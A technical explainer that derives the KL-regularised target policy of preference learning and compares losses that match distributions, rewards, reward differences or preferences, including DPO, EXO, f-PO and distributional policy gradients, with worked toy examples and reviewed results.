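# Four ways to write a preference-learning loss: matching policy distributions, reward values, reward differences or preferences

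## The target policy that all four losses share

Given a prompt, a language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a completion gives the probability of the whole completion. Training on a large body of text brings the model's probabilities close to the frequencies in that text, but this does not necessarily make good answers likely. In preference learning, a later stage of training, developers use human or machine judgements of completions to shift probability towards the better ones.

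*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the older recipe for preference learning, which has three stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on demonstrations of good answers, then collect human comparisons between pairs of answers and fit a reward model to them, and finally run reinforcement learning against that reward model. The paper's own method, DPO, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, and many alternatives have followed.

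Many of these methods have the same target, the policy that best balances reward against closeness to the starting model. This policy has an explicit formula. The losses differ in what they compare with it: probabilities, the rewards those probabilities imply, differences between two such rewards, or the preferences those differences predict. The formula is hard to use because it contains a sum over every completion the model could write, and much of the difference between the methods is in how they handle that sum.

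### The objective

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is a completion, meaning a full answer to it. The policy $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the language model seen as a probability distribution over completions. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and here the action is the entire completion. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) treats the whole token sequence as one arm of a bandit problem, meaning one choice with one payoff. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from which training starts, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a single number for the quality of a completion. The algebra is the same whether the reward comes from a reward model, a human rating, or an automatic check such as the share of unit tests that a program passes.

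If the only goal is to maximise average reward, the optimal policy is degenerate and puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring completion. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) calls this preference collapse. One problem is the loss of variety. The other, which Rafailov and colleagues also raise, is that a reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, so a high score on very different text is unreliable.

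The usual remedy is a penalty on distance from the reference policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The logarithm in this sum (natural throughout) is the log-ratio of a completion, written $\ell_\pi(y)$. It is positive if training has raised the completion's probability and negative if training has lowered it. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over completions drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping the two policies generally changes its value.

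Subtracting the penalty from the reward gives the KL-regularised objective:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The constant $\beta>0$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference. In practice, the objective is also averaged over prompts. If the policy's probabilities for one prompt can vary independently of those for another, the best policy overall is the best one on each prompt, so the derivation needs only a single fixed $x$.

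### Solving it

Both terms of $J$ are averages over the same distribution, so they fit under one expectation:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)-\beta\,\ell_\pi(y)\big]$$

Now write the reward as $\beta\log\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, which changes nothing, and merge the logarithms:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right]$$

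This is nearly a KL divergence. The obstacle is the denominator: after multiplication by $\exp(r/\beta)$ the reference probabilities in general no longer sum to one, so they do not form a distribution. Their sum is the partition function (the name comes from statistical physics),

$$Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

and dividing by it produces a proper distribution, the target policy:

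$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

Putting $\pi^*$ into the denominator of $J$ introduces a factor of $1/Z(x)$ there, and an added term $\beta\log Z(x)$ compensates for it. The result is an exact identity:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Lambert goes through the same steps line by line in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his online book on learning from human feedback. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the identity in this final form and credits the solution to earlier work by Levine.

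The second term does not depend on $\pi$. By Gibbs' inequality, the first is never positive and is zero only at $\pi=\pi^*$. So the target policy is the unique maximiser, and the maximum is $\beta\log Z(x)$. Every other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the target, so raising the objective is equivalent to reducing that divergence.

The formula multiplies each completion's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. A completion with zero probability under the reference policy therefore stays at zero whatever its reward. A large $\beta$ keeps the target close to the reference, and as $\beta$ shrinks, the target approaches the collapsed policy that puts all probability on the top-scoring completion. However, $\beta$ determines the total movement only if the reference stays fixed. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*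 (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) shows that $N$ rounds of training at the same $\beta$, with each round's optimum serving as the next round's reference, end at the target policy for $\beta/N$.

### Three completions

In a toy example, one prompt has only three possible completions, A, B and C, and $\beta=1$. The rewards are chosen so that their exponentials are round numbers.

| | A | B | C | Sum |
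|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Reward $r$ | 0 | 0.693 | 1.504 | |
| $\exp(r/\beta)$ | 1 | 2 | 4.5 | |
| $\pi_{\text{ref}}\cdot\exp(r/\beta)$ | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 2.00 |
| Target probability $\pi^*$ | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

The partition function is the 2.00 at the end of the fourth row, so $\log Z=0.693$. Leaving the model unchanged gives an average reward of 0.509 with no KL penalty. Always answering C gives a reward of 1.504 but a KL penalty of $\log(1/0.20)=1.609$, for a total of −0.105, which is worse than leaving the model unchanged. The target policy gives an average reward of 0.885 with a penalty of 0.192, for a total of 0.693, which equals $\log Z$, as the identity states.

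Completion B's probability does not change, even though its reward is positive and above the reference policy's average of 0.509. A completion's log-ratio under $\pi^*$ is $r/\beta-\log Z$, so its probability rises only if its reward exceeds $\beta\log Z$. Matrenok and colleagues interpret this quantity as a threshold, and B's reward equals it. The sign of a reward is irrelevant. Adding 5 to all three rewards multiplies $Z$ by $e^5$ and raises the threshold by 5, so the target policy stays the same.

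$\beta\log Z(x)$ is also the maximum of the objective, so it measures how well any policy could do on a given prompt. Researchers in reinforcement learning call it the soft value of the prompt, and *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) writes it as $V^*(x)=\tau\log Z(x)$, with $\tau$ in the role of $\beta$. A completion therefore gains probability only if its reward exceeds the best policy's average reward minus its penalty. Lowering $\beta$ raises this threshold. At $\beta=0.1$, the threshold in the example is 1.343, the target probability of B falls to about 0.0005, and C gets almost all the rest.

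### Why nobody adds up the partition function

In this example the sum has three terms, but a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{47}$ different sequences of just ten tokens, and the count grows exponentially with length. Without a limit on length, the set of completions is infinite. The set is still countable, as Matrenok and colleagues point out, and the sum is finite if the reward has an upper bound, so $Z(x)$ is well defined. However, it can't be computed by enumeration, and its value is different for every prompt, so it would have to be computed for each one.

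Sampling is the obvious substitute. The partition function is an average over the reference policy's own completions,

$$Z(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

so one can draw some completions, score them, and average the exponentials. The exponential makes this awkward. In the example C accounts for a fifth of the samples and 45% of the sum, and at $\beta=0.1$ it accounts for more than 99.9% of it. With a real model the completions that matter most may be rare enough that a modest sample contains none of them. Rafailov and colleagues call the estimate expensive and arrange their loss so as not to need it.

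### Four equations that hold at the target

Each of the four losses starts from an equation that holds for the target policy $\pi^*$, replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained, and penalises the difference between the two sides.

The most direct equation is between probabilities:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi^*(y\mid x)\quad\text{for every } y$$

Nothing is lost here, since this is the goal itself. The partition function is inside $\pi^*$ as a divisor.

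Taking logarithms of the target formula, multiplying by $\beta$ and rearranging gives an equation between reward values:

$$\beta\,\ell_\pi(y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)$$

The left side, $\beta$ times the log-ratio, is the policy's implicit reward. In the example, the target policy's implicit rewards are −0.693 for A, 0 for B and 0.811 for C, each equal to the original reward minus 0.693. If we use any policy's implicit reward as the reward in the KL-regularised objective, the partition function is 1 and the target policy is that same policy. This is why Rafailov and colleagues subtitled their paper *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. Logarithms are reversible, so this step also loses no information, as long as $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)>0$. The new form is more convenient because a single completion and its score now give an equation, though that equation still contains $Z(x)$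 as an unknown offset for each prompt.

It drops out at the next step. The partition function depends on the prompt and not on the completion, so subtracting the equation for one completion $y_2$ from the equation for another, $y_1$, removes it:

$$\beta\,\ell_\pi(y_1)-\beta\,\ell_\pi(y_2)=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

An equation that relates two completions does not fix the level of their implicit rewards. For C and A, both sides equal 1.504, and they would still equal 1.504 if both implicit rewards were higher by the same amount. The equation alone therefore does not determine whether either completion should become more likely than it was.

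The last equation replaces reward differences with preferences, and for that it needs an assumption about how preferences arise. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It posits a hidden reward behind people's choices and sets

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma(\Delta),\qquad \Delta=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $y_1\succ y_2$ means that the judge prefers $y_1$. Put as odds, $y_1$ is the favourite by $e^{\Delta}$ to one. In the example the model predicts a preference for C over A with probability 0.818, for C over B with probability 0.692, and for B over A with probability 0.667. Only differences enter, which is why *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) concludes that differences between completions to the same prompt are all one can hope to learn from such data. Multiplying the rewards is another matter.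 Doubling them would push the preference for C over A to 0.953, so the model does fix a scale. It also has no room for cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A; Raheja and Pochhi count these, along with disagreement between annotators, among the ways in which real judgements violate it.

Substituting implicit rewards for rewards gives the equation between preferences:

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_\pi(y_1)-\beta\,\ell_\pi(y_2)\big)=p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)$$

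Now neither $Z(x)$ nor any reward value appears, and human comparisons are enough to train on. (Rafailov and colleagues show that the same cancellation works for rankings of more than two completions, under a generalisation called the Plackett–Luce model.)

How much information this last step loses depends on whether the data are preference probabilities or individual labels. Because $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, a known preference probability of 0.818 determines the reward difference, 1.504. But a dataset holds individual labels, and a label favouring C is the more likely result whether the difference is 0.5 or 5. The size of the difference shows only in how often C wins, here about 82 times in 100 comparisons with A, and a typical dataset does not repeat a comparison 100 times.

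### Why the four have one solution

Each equation in the list follows from the one above it. Deriving them in the reverse order might seem harder, because the reward's absolute level cancels in the reward differences.

Start from the preferences. Because $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, equal preference probabilities mean equal differences, so the equation between differences holds for every pair in the data. Let $g(y)$ be the implicit reward of $y$ minus its actual reward. The equation for a pair then amounts to $g(y_1)=g(y_2)$. Picture the completions as points, with a line between any two that some comparison joins. If the lines connect all the points, directly or through intermediate ones, $g$ has the same value $c$ everywhere, and therefore

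$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{c}{\beta}\right)$$

Because probabilities sum to one, summing both sides over $y$ gives $1=Z(x)\exp(c/\beta)$, so $c=-\beta\log Z(x)$ and $\pi=\pi^*$. Normalisation therefore determines the missing level without any need to compute $Z$. Gao and colleagues give a short version of this argument for the case where the equation holds for all pairs.

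In the example, two comparisons are enough to determine the target policy. B's reward is 0.693 higher than A's, so B's probability is $(0.30/0.50)\times 2=1.2$ times A's. Likewise, C's probability is $(0.20/0.30)\times 2.25=1.5$ times B's. If A has probability $a$, then B has $1.2a$ and C has $1.8a$. These sum to $4a$, so A has probability 0.25, B has 0.30 and C has 0.45. Comparing C with A would add no information.

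Rafailov and colleagues reach the same result by starting from rewards. They group together all reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt. All the functions in a group predict the same preferences and have the same target policy, but only the one whose partition function is 1 has the form of an implicit reward. In the example, that function is (−0.693, 0, 0.811), and its partition function is $0.50\times0.5+0.30\times1+0.20\times2.25=1$.

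A squared error is zero only when the two quantities it compares are equal, and the logistic loss on preference labels is lowest on average when the predicted probability is the true one. So with unlimited data, $\pi^*$ is the only minimiser of all four losses, provided that the rewards used for matching values and differences are the same ones that generate the preferences. *FestDPO* (2026) states part of this result, that the preference loss and the KL-regularised objective share one optimal policy under the Bradley–Terry model.

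A real training run only partly meets the conditions for this equivalence. The comparisons have to connect all the completions, otherwise the ratio between unconnected groups is undetermined. The policy also has to be flexible enough to represent the target. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) shows that this assumption matters by proving that, under ordinary constraints such as early stopping or weight decay, substituting policies for rewards is no longer strictly valid.

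## Matching the policy distribution

A real training run stops short of the target policy, so it matters how the loss ranks policies close to the target. Since the goal is a distribution, the obvious ranking is by distance from that distribution. If the distance is the KL divergence from $\pi^*$, this ranking matches the KL-regularised objective exactly, because a policy falls short of the optimum by $\beta$ times that divergence. An error in a reward difference has no such fixed effect on the objective, because the effect depends on how much probability the policy gives to the two completions.

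Some goals also describe a distribution of completions rather than any single completion. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, trained a model to write biographies, half of which would contain more female than male pronouns. The target distribution for this goal has the same form as $\pi^*$, with weighted features of the text in place of $r/\beta$. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that if 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another, a policy that simply maximises reward always gives the majority's answer, whereas a policy that matches a distribution can reproduce the split.

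### Forward and reverse KL

The KL divergence is not symmetric, so there are two ways to measure the distance to $\pi^*$:

$$\text{reverse: }\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\qquad \text{forward: }\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi^*(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

The reverse KL is an average over completions from the trained policy, and the forward KL is an average over completions from the target. In the example with completions A, B and C, the policy that always answers C has a reverse KL of only 0.799, because the target gives C a probability of 0.45. Its forward KL is infinite, because it gives A and B zero probability while the target gives them a combined probability of 0.55.

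If the model is still untrained but $\beta$ is lowered to 0.1, the target puts almost all its probability on C. The forward KL is 1.61, because the policy gives C a probability of only 0.20 where the target gives it nearly 1. The reverse KL is 8.34, because the policy puts the other 80% of its probability on answers that the target almost never produces. So the forward KL is large when the policy gives too little probability to answers that are likely under the target, while the reverse KL is large when it puts substantial probability on answers the target almost rules out. A model too limited to represent $\pi^*$ has to compromise between these errors, so minimizing the two divergences leads to different policies.

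### How each divergence meets the partition function

Write $\nabla$ for the gradient with respect to the model's weights. The gradient of the reverse KL is

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\left(\ell_\pi(y)-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}+\log Z(x)\right)\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

The average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over the policy's own samples is zero, since $\sum_y\pi\,\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\sum_y\pi=\nabla 1=0$. Because $\log Z(x)$ is the same for every completion to a prompt, its term in the gradient also averages to zero, and we can drop it. The remaining terms are the ordinary gradient of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, up to a factor of $-\beta$. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for the last stage of the older recipe, therefore approximately minimises the reverse KL to $\pi^*$ without computing $Z$. Go and colleagues credit this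 equivalence to earlier work by Korbak and co-authors.

The constant cancels only on average, so it adds noise for any one sampled completion. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, a number that does not depend on the completion. At the target policy, $r/\beta-\ell_\pi$ equals $\log Z$ for every completion, so a baseline of $\log Z$ would remove all the noise there. Go and colleagues subtract a moving average instead, and in their tests the reverse-KL runs benefited most.

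The drawback of the reverse KL is that it requires samples from the current policy. The policy changes during training, so the model has to keep generating new completions and a reward model has to keep scoring them.

For the forward KL the gradient is simpler:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

This is supervised fine-tuning on completions drawn from the target. But nobody can draw them directly, because the formula for $\pi^*$ scores finished completions and gives no cheap way to produce one token by token. The way round is importance weighting, in which one samples from a different distribution and weights each sample by how much more likely it is under the target. With the reference policy as the source,

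$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

In the example, the weights are 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 2.25 for C. They average to one over the reference policy's samples only if $Z$ is correct. An estimate of $Z$ that is 20% too high shrinks all the weights for that prompt by the same factor, which makes the training step smaller without changing its direction. With many prompts, errors of different sizes also change how much each prompt contributes to the step.

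### Distributional policy gradients

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman, 2019) trained sequence models on the forward KL in this way and called the method the distributional policy gradient. It described an on-policy version and a version that samples from a separate proposal model, and preferred the second because it was more stable. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) made the proposal adaptive. The proposal starts as the original language model, and a copy of the trained policy replaces it whenever the policy gets closer to the target than the proposal. Training converged faster with these replacements.

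Go and colleagues extended the method to all f-divergences. Take a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$ and average $f(\pi/\pi^*)$ over the target. Choosing $f(t)=t\log t$ gives the reverse KL, $f(t)=-\log t$ the forward KL, and other choices give the total variation distance (half the summed absolute differences in probability) and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL. (*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* studies the same family in another role, as the penalty for leaving the starting model, where the choice of $f$ changes the target itself.) For every member of the family the gradient is

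$$\nabla D_f=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\right)\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

This requires the actual value of $\pi^*$, and therefore an estimate of $Z$, except with the reverse KL, where the constant drops out. Go and colleagues estimate $Z$ with a running average over all samples since training began. Each completion sampled from the current policy contributes $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/\pi(y\mid x)$, whose expected value is $Z$ whatever the policy. In the example, samples from the untrained policy contribute 1, 2 or 4.5, depending on the completion. At the target, the three values are 0.50/0.25, 0.60/0.30 and 0.90/0.45, which all equal 2. The samples therefore vary less as the policy approaches the target. In the one case that Go and colleagues checked, the estimate converged to the true value.

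This works best when there is only one $Z$ to learn, as when a model generates text with no prompt. A dialogue model has a different $Z$ for every prompt, and each prompt may appear only once, which leaves no earlier estimates to average.

The experiments covered thirteen tasks, mostly with the smallest GPT-2 model (117 million parameters). In one group of tasks, the model had to include a given word. The rarest was "Wikileaks", which the untrained model used in about 8 texts per million. If the target is the original model restricted to texts with that word, $Z$ is $8\times10^{-6}$, so at the start about one sample in 125,000 has an importance weight of 125,000 and all the others have a weight of zero. Unsurprisingly, the forward KL trained badly on these word tasks. Every other divergence gave better results, even when Go and colleagues measured the outcome by forward KL. Neither a policy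 with the same architecture as the target nor larger batches fixed this, so sampling noise seems a better explanation than limited capacity.

On a task that rewarded positive sentiment, minimizing the reverse KL gave the highest sentiment score and the lowest reverse KL, but it produced less varied texts and failed to reduce the other three divergences. The Jensen–Shannon divergence gave the best balance of reward and variety. The ordering held for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

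### Normalising over K completions

If each prompt has its own $Z$ and only a few samples, one can give up on estimating the full sum and normalise over the samples at hand. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, do this in a method called efficient exact optimisation (EXO). For each prompt they draw $K$ completions from the reference policy and compute two sets of shares:

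$$q_\pi(i)=\frac{\exp(\ell_\pi(y_i))}{\sum_{j=1}^K\exp(\ell_\pi(y_j))},\qquad q_r(i)=\frac{\exp(r(x,y_i)/\beta)}{\sum_{j=1}^K\exp(r(x,y_j)/\beta)}$$

The shares $q_\pi$ reflect how much training has raised each completion's probability relative to the others, and the shares $q_r$ reflect how much it should have. The loss is $\mathrm{KL}(q_\pi\,\|\,q_r)$. Ji and colleagues prove that its gradient approaches that of the true reverse KL as $K\to\infty$. Since the samples come from the frozen reference policy, one can draw and score them once, before training.

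With A, B and C all in the sample, the reward shares are in the ratio 1:2:4.5, or 0.133, 0.267 and 0.600. These differ from the target probabilities because the sample contains each completion once, however often the reference policy would produce it. Matching the shares still determines the target policy, because it fixes how all three completions compare.

When a sample contains only A and C, the loss depends only on the ratio between their probabilities, each measured relative to the reference. The reward shares are 0.182 and 0.818, a ratio of 1 to 4.5. The target policy matches them, but so does a policy that gives A 0.10, B 0.72 and C 0.18, because its probabilities for A and C are 0.2 and 0.9 times those of the reference. This policy has zero loss on the pair even though C, the best answer, has become less likely than before training. Its reverse KL to the target is 0.374, about twice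 that of the untrained model (0.184). The error affects the loss only when the sample includes B.

One objection is that a sum over a few samples is a biased stand-in for $Z$. To see the bias, suppose we draw $K$ completions from the reference policy, compute the reward shares, and add up the share that goes to C. If the normalisation were perfect, the average of C's share over many draws would be its target probability.

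| Completions per draw, $K$ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of C | 0.200 | 0.287 | 0.359 | 0.403 | 0.450 |

Small samples bias these shares towards the reference probability of 0.20, so using them as estimates of $\pi^*$ would mean training towards the wrong policy.

EXO avoids the worst of this bias because it normalises both sides over the same few completions. At the target policy, $\ell_\pi$ and $r/\beta$ differ by $\log Z$ for every completion, so the two sets of shares agree exactly in every sample. For $K$ of 2 or more, a policy that can represent $\pi^*$ therefore still reaches zero loss at $\pi^*$, and only there if the samples eventually link all the completions. The bias still affects the path training takes and, when no available policy can match the target exactly, which one has the lowest loss. The claim that EXO moves in the same direction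 as reinforcement learning applies only to infinite $K$.

Small samples can also have poor coverage, meaning that they leave out completions to which the policy gives, or could give, probability. At $K=4$, 41% of draws contain no C, and no normalisation method can recover information about a missing completion.

Ji and colleagues tested the effect of $K$ on a task with a known reward, in which GPT-2 Large writes positive film reviews. As $K$ grew, EXO's trade-off between reward and distance from the starting model began to stabilise, which suggests that a modest $K$ was enough for this task. They also ran the loss with its arguments swapped, $\mathrm{KL}(q_r\,\|\,q_\pi)$, which approaches the forward KL. That version did better with four completions than with preference pairs, but got worse with eight. More samples should bring the loss closer to the forward KL, so the decline suggests that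 the problem is the divergence rather than poor normalisation, though this is one small task.

### Two completions make a pairwise loss

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *f-PO*, apply the whole f-divergence family to these shares. They multiply the log-ratio by $\beta$ instead of dividing the reward by it, which leaves the condition for a perfect match unchanged. For two completions, dividing top and bottom by the first exponential gives

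$$q_\pi(1)=\frac{\exp(\beta\ell_\pi(y_1))}{\exp(\beta\ell_\pi(y_1))+\exp(\beta\ell_\pi(y_2))}=\sigma\big(\beta\ell_\pi(y_1)-\beta\ell_\pi(y_2)\big)$$

This is the preference probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the policy's implicit rewards. So at $K=2$ a loss designed to match distributions is a pairwise loss, and the level of the implicit rewards has cancelled. (Bregman preference optimisation, another family that includes DPO, also works on pairs.)

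Most datasets have a label in place of the reward share. Han and colleagues, like Ji and colleagues, set the winner's share to $1-\varepsilon$ and the loser's to $\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ small. Writing $\Delta$ for the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's, the loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,f\!\left(\frac{\sigma(\Delta)}{1-\varepsilon}\right)+\varepsilon\,f\!\left(\frac{\sigma(-\Delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

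Setting $f(t)=-\log t$ gives DPO's loss as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, and $f(t)=t\log t$ gives EXO's. DPO corresponds to forward KL and EXO to reverse KL as the terms are used here, but Han and colleagues swap the two labels.

With labels of this kind, the divergences no longer share a solution. Suppose judges prefer C to A 81.8% of the time and the dataset contains unlimited repeats of this comparison. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy predicts 81.8%, which corresponds to the true reward difference of 1.504. EXO's is lowest at an implicit reward difference of $(2\times0.818-1)\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ that is 2.92, about twice the true value, and it changes with $\varepsilon$. The policy that minimizes EXO's loss is therefore not $\pi^*$ in general when the loss uses single labels, although it is when the loss uses scores from a reward model.

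The usual distinction between covering and seeking modes also loses much of its meaning over two outcomes, because there is only one number to match. The choice of $f$ then controls how strongly each pair affects $\Delta$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, a pair whose implicit rewards are equal gives a gradient with respect to $\Delta$ of magnitude 0.49 under DPO and 1.15 under EXO. If the policy badly misorders the pair, at $\Delta=-4$, the magnitude rises to 0.97 under DPO and falls to 0.15 under EXO. EXO therefore gives very little weight to the pairs that the policy misorders most, which may help if many of those labels are mistakes.

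### Which divergence did best

Han and colleagues compared six divergences on the open model Pythia-2.8B. The α-divergence did best. It moves from EXO's divergence to DPO's as α goes from near 0 to near 1, and the best value they tried was 0.1, close to EXO. Jeffrey's divergence, the sum of the two KLs, was also competitive. The table shows the percentage of the time GPT-4 preferred a method's output to the supervised fine-tuned model's, on summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and on helpful dialogue (HH). "Labels" means training on preference pairs, and "scores" means training on completions scored by a reward model.

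| | TL;DR, labels | TL;DR, scores | HH, labels | HH, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.0 | 70.0 | 58.0 | 75.5 |
| PPO | – | 77.0 | – | 66.5 |
| EXO | 83.0 | 88.5 | 73.0 | 83.5 |
| f-PO with α-divergence | 84.0 | 87.5 | 80.5 | 85.0 |

The first three rows are Ji and colleagues' results, which Han and colleagues reused without rerunning the methods. Han and colleagues' table lists EXO's 88.5 as 84.5, which turns a one-point deficit for f-PO into a three-point lead. DPO's low scores also call for some caution, since Ji and colleagues gave DPO and EXO the same hyperparameters in this comparison. Even so, the 26-point gap on TL;DR labels is hard to dismiss, and it comes from changing $f$ on the same pairs.

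On larger models the effect was much smaller. Han and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B in four set-ups. f-PO beat the strongest baseline, SimPO, by 0.6 to 2.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to instructions, with a correction for length. They report the best result over a range of α, which favours f-PO somewhat. These runs also use SimPO's formula, which drops the reference policy and divides each log-probability by the completion's length. The results show that $f$ can matter in a pairwise loss, but the target policy is no longer $\pi^*$.

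### Learning the distribution behind the preferences

All these methods take $\pi^*$ as given. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) questions this target, arguing that it is circular to defend the KL-regularised objective by proving convergence to its maximiser. The paper also describes a dilemma in choosing $\beta$. If $\beta$ is fixed, the policy stays tied to the reference even with unlimited data, but if $\beta$ shrinks as data accumulate, the policy collapses onto the top-scoring answer.

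Its alternative is to posit an ideal language model, written $\pi^\circ$ here to keep it apart from the target policy, and to assume that people's preferences reveal its probabilities:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{\pi^\circ(y_1\mid x)^\gamma}{\pi^\circ(y_1\mid x)^\gamma+\pi^\circ(y_2\mid x)^\gamma}$$

This is a Bradley–Terry model whose reward is $\gamma\log\pi^\circ$, where $\gamma$ controls how strongly preferences depend on the probabilities. In the example, judges prefer B to A by 2 to 1 and C to A by 4.5 to 1, so with $\gamma=1$ the ideal model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.133, 0.267 and 0.600. The target policy gives C only 0.45 because the reference policy gives A 2.5 times the probability of C.

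Xiao and colleagues want the same distribution and call the reference policy's influence an algorithmic bias. They replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards variety regardless of the starting model. But the reference policy also keeps the model from writing gibberish. A distribution that depends on reward alone must cover every possible string, so they restrict theirs to responses that resemble natural language. Using PPO, they reduced the divergence between the trained model and the reward model's distribution, though it stayed well above zero. It fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller OPT-1.3B.

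*Beyond RLHF* derives three objectives from its assumption. Preference maximum likelihood fits the policy's own probabilities to the labels, like DPO without the reference terms inside the logistic function. Preference distillation first fits a reward model and then trains the policy to reproduce the preference probabilities that the reward model predicts. Both are pairwise losses. The remaining objective does match a distribution. It minimises the reverse KL to the ideal model, with a fitted reward $\hat r$ standing in for the unknown $\gamma\log\pi^\circ$, and amounts to maximising

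$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)]+\gamma H(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $H$ is the entropy. Without the entropy term this is the usual KL-regularised objective. The paper adds a KL penalty to all three objectives in practice and sets it to zero in the proofs.

For preference maximum likelihood and preference distillation, the paper proves that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the trained policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies, up to constants,

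$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\circ\,\|\,\hat\pi)\ \lesssim\ \frac{C_\Pi}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration, and $C_\Pi$ is a coverage coefficient, which is large when the training completions are a poor guide to errors on the ideal model's completions. The bound is $O(1/n)$, so doubling the data halves it. The bound for the reverse-KL objective has the same rate but replaces $C_\Pi$ with a coefficient for the reward models alone, because the policy trains on its own samples and the old comparisons are used only to fit the reward. This coefficient is no larger than $C_\Pi$ if every distribution that a reward model implies is also an available policy.

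*Beyond RLHF* presents this as the first theoretical confirmation that RLHF outperforms DPO. That claim is too strong, because a smaller upper bound on one method's error does not show that the other method's error is larger. The conditions are also demanding: preferences must follow the assumed formula, the ideal model must be one of a finite set of policies, and rewards must stay within a fixed range. The hidden constants grow exponentially with that range. The theorems also assume that training finds the exact minimum, so they ignore the instability of reinforcement learning, a main reason to want alternatives to it.

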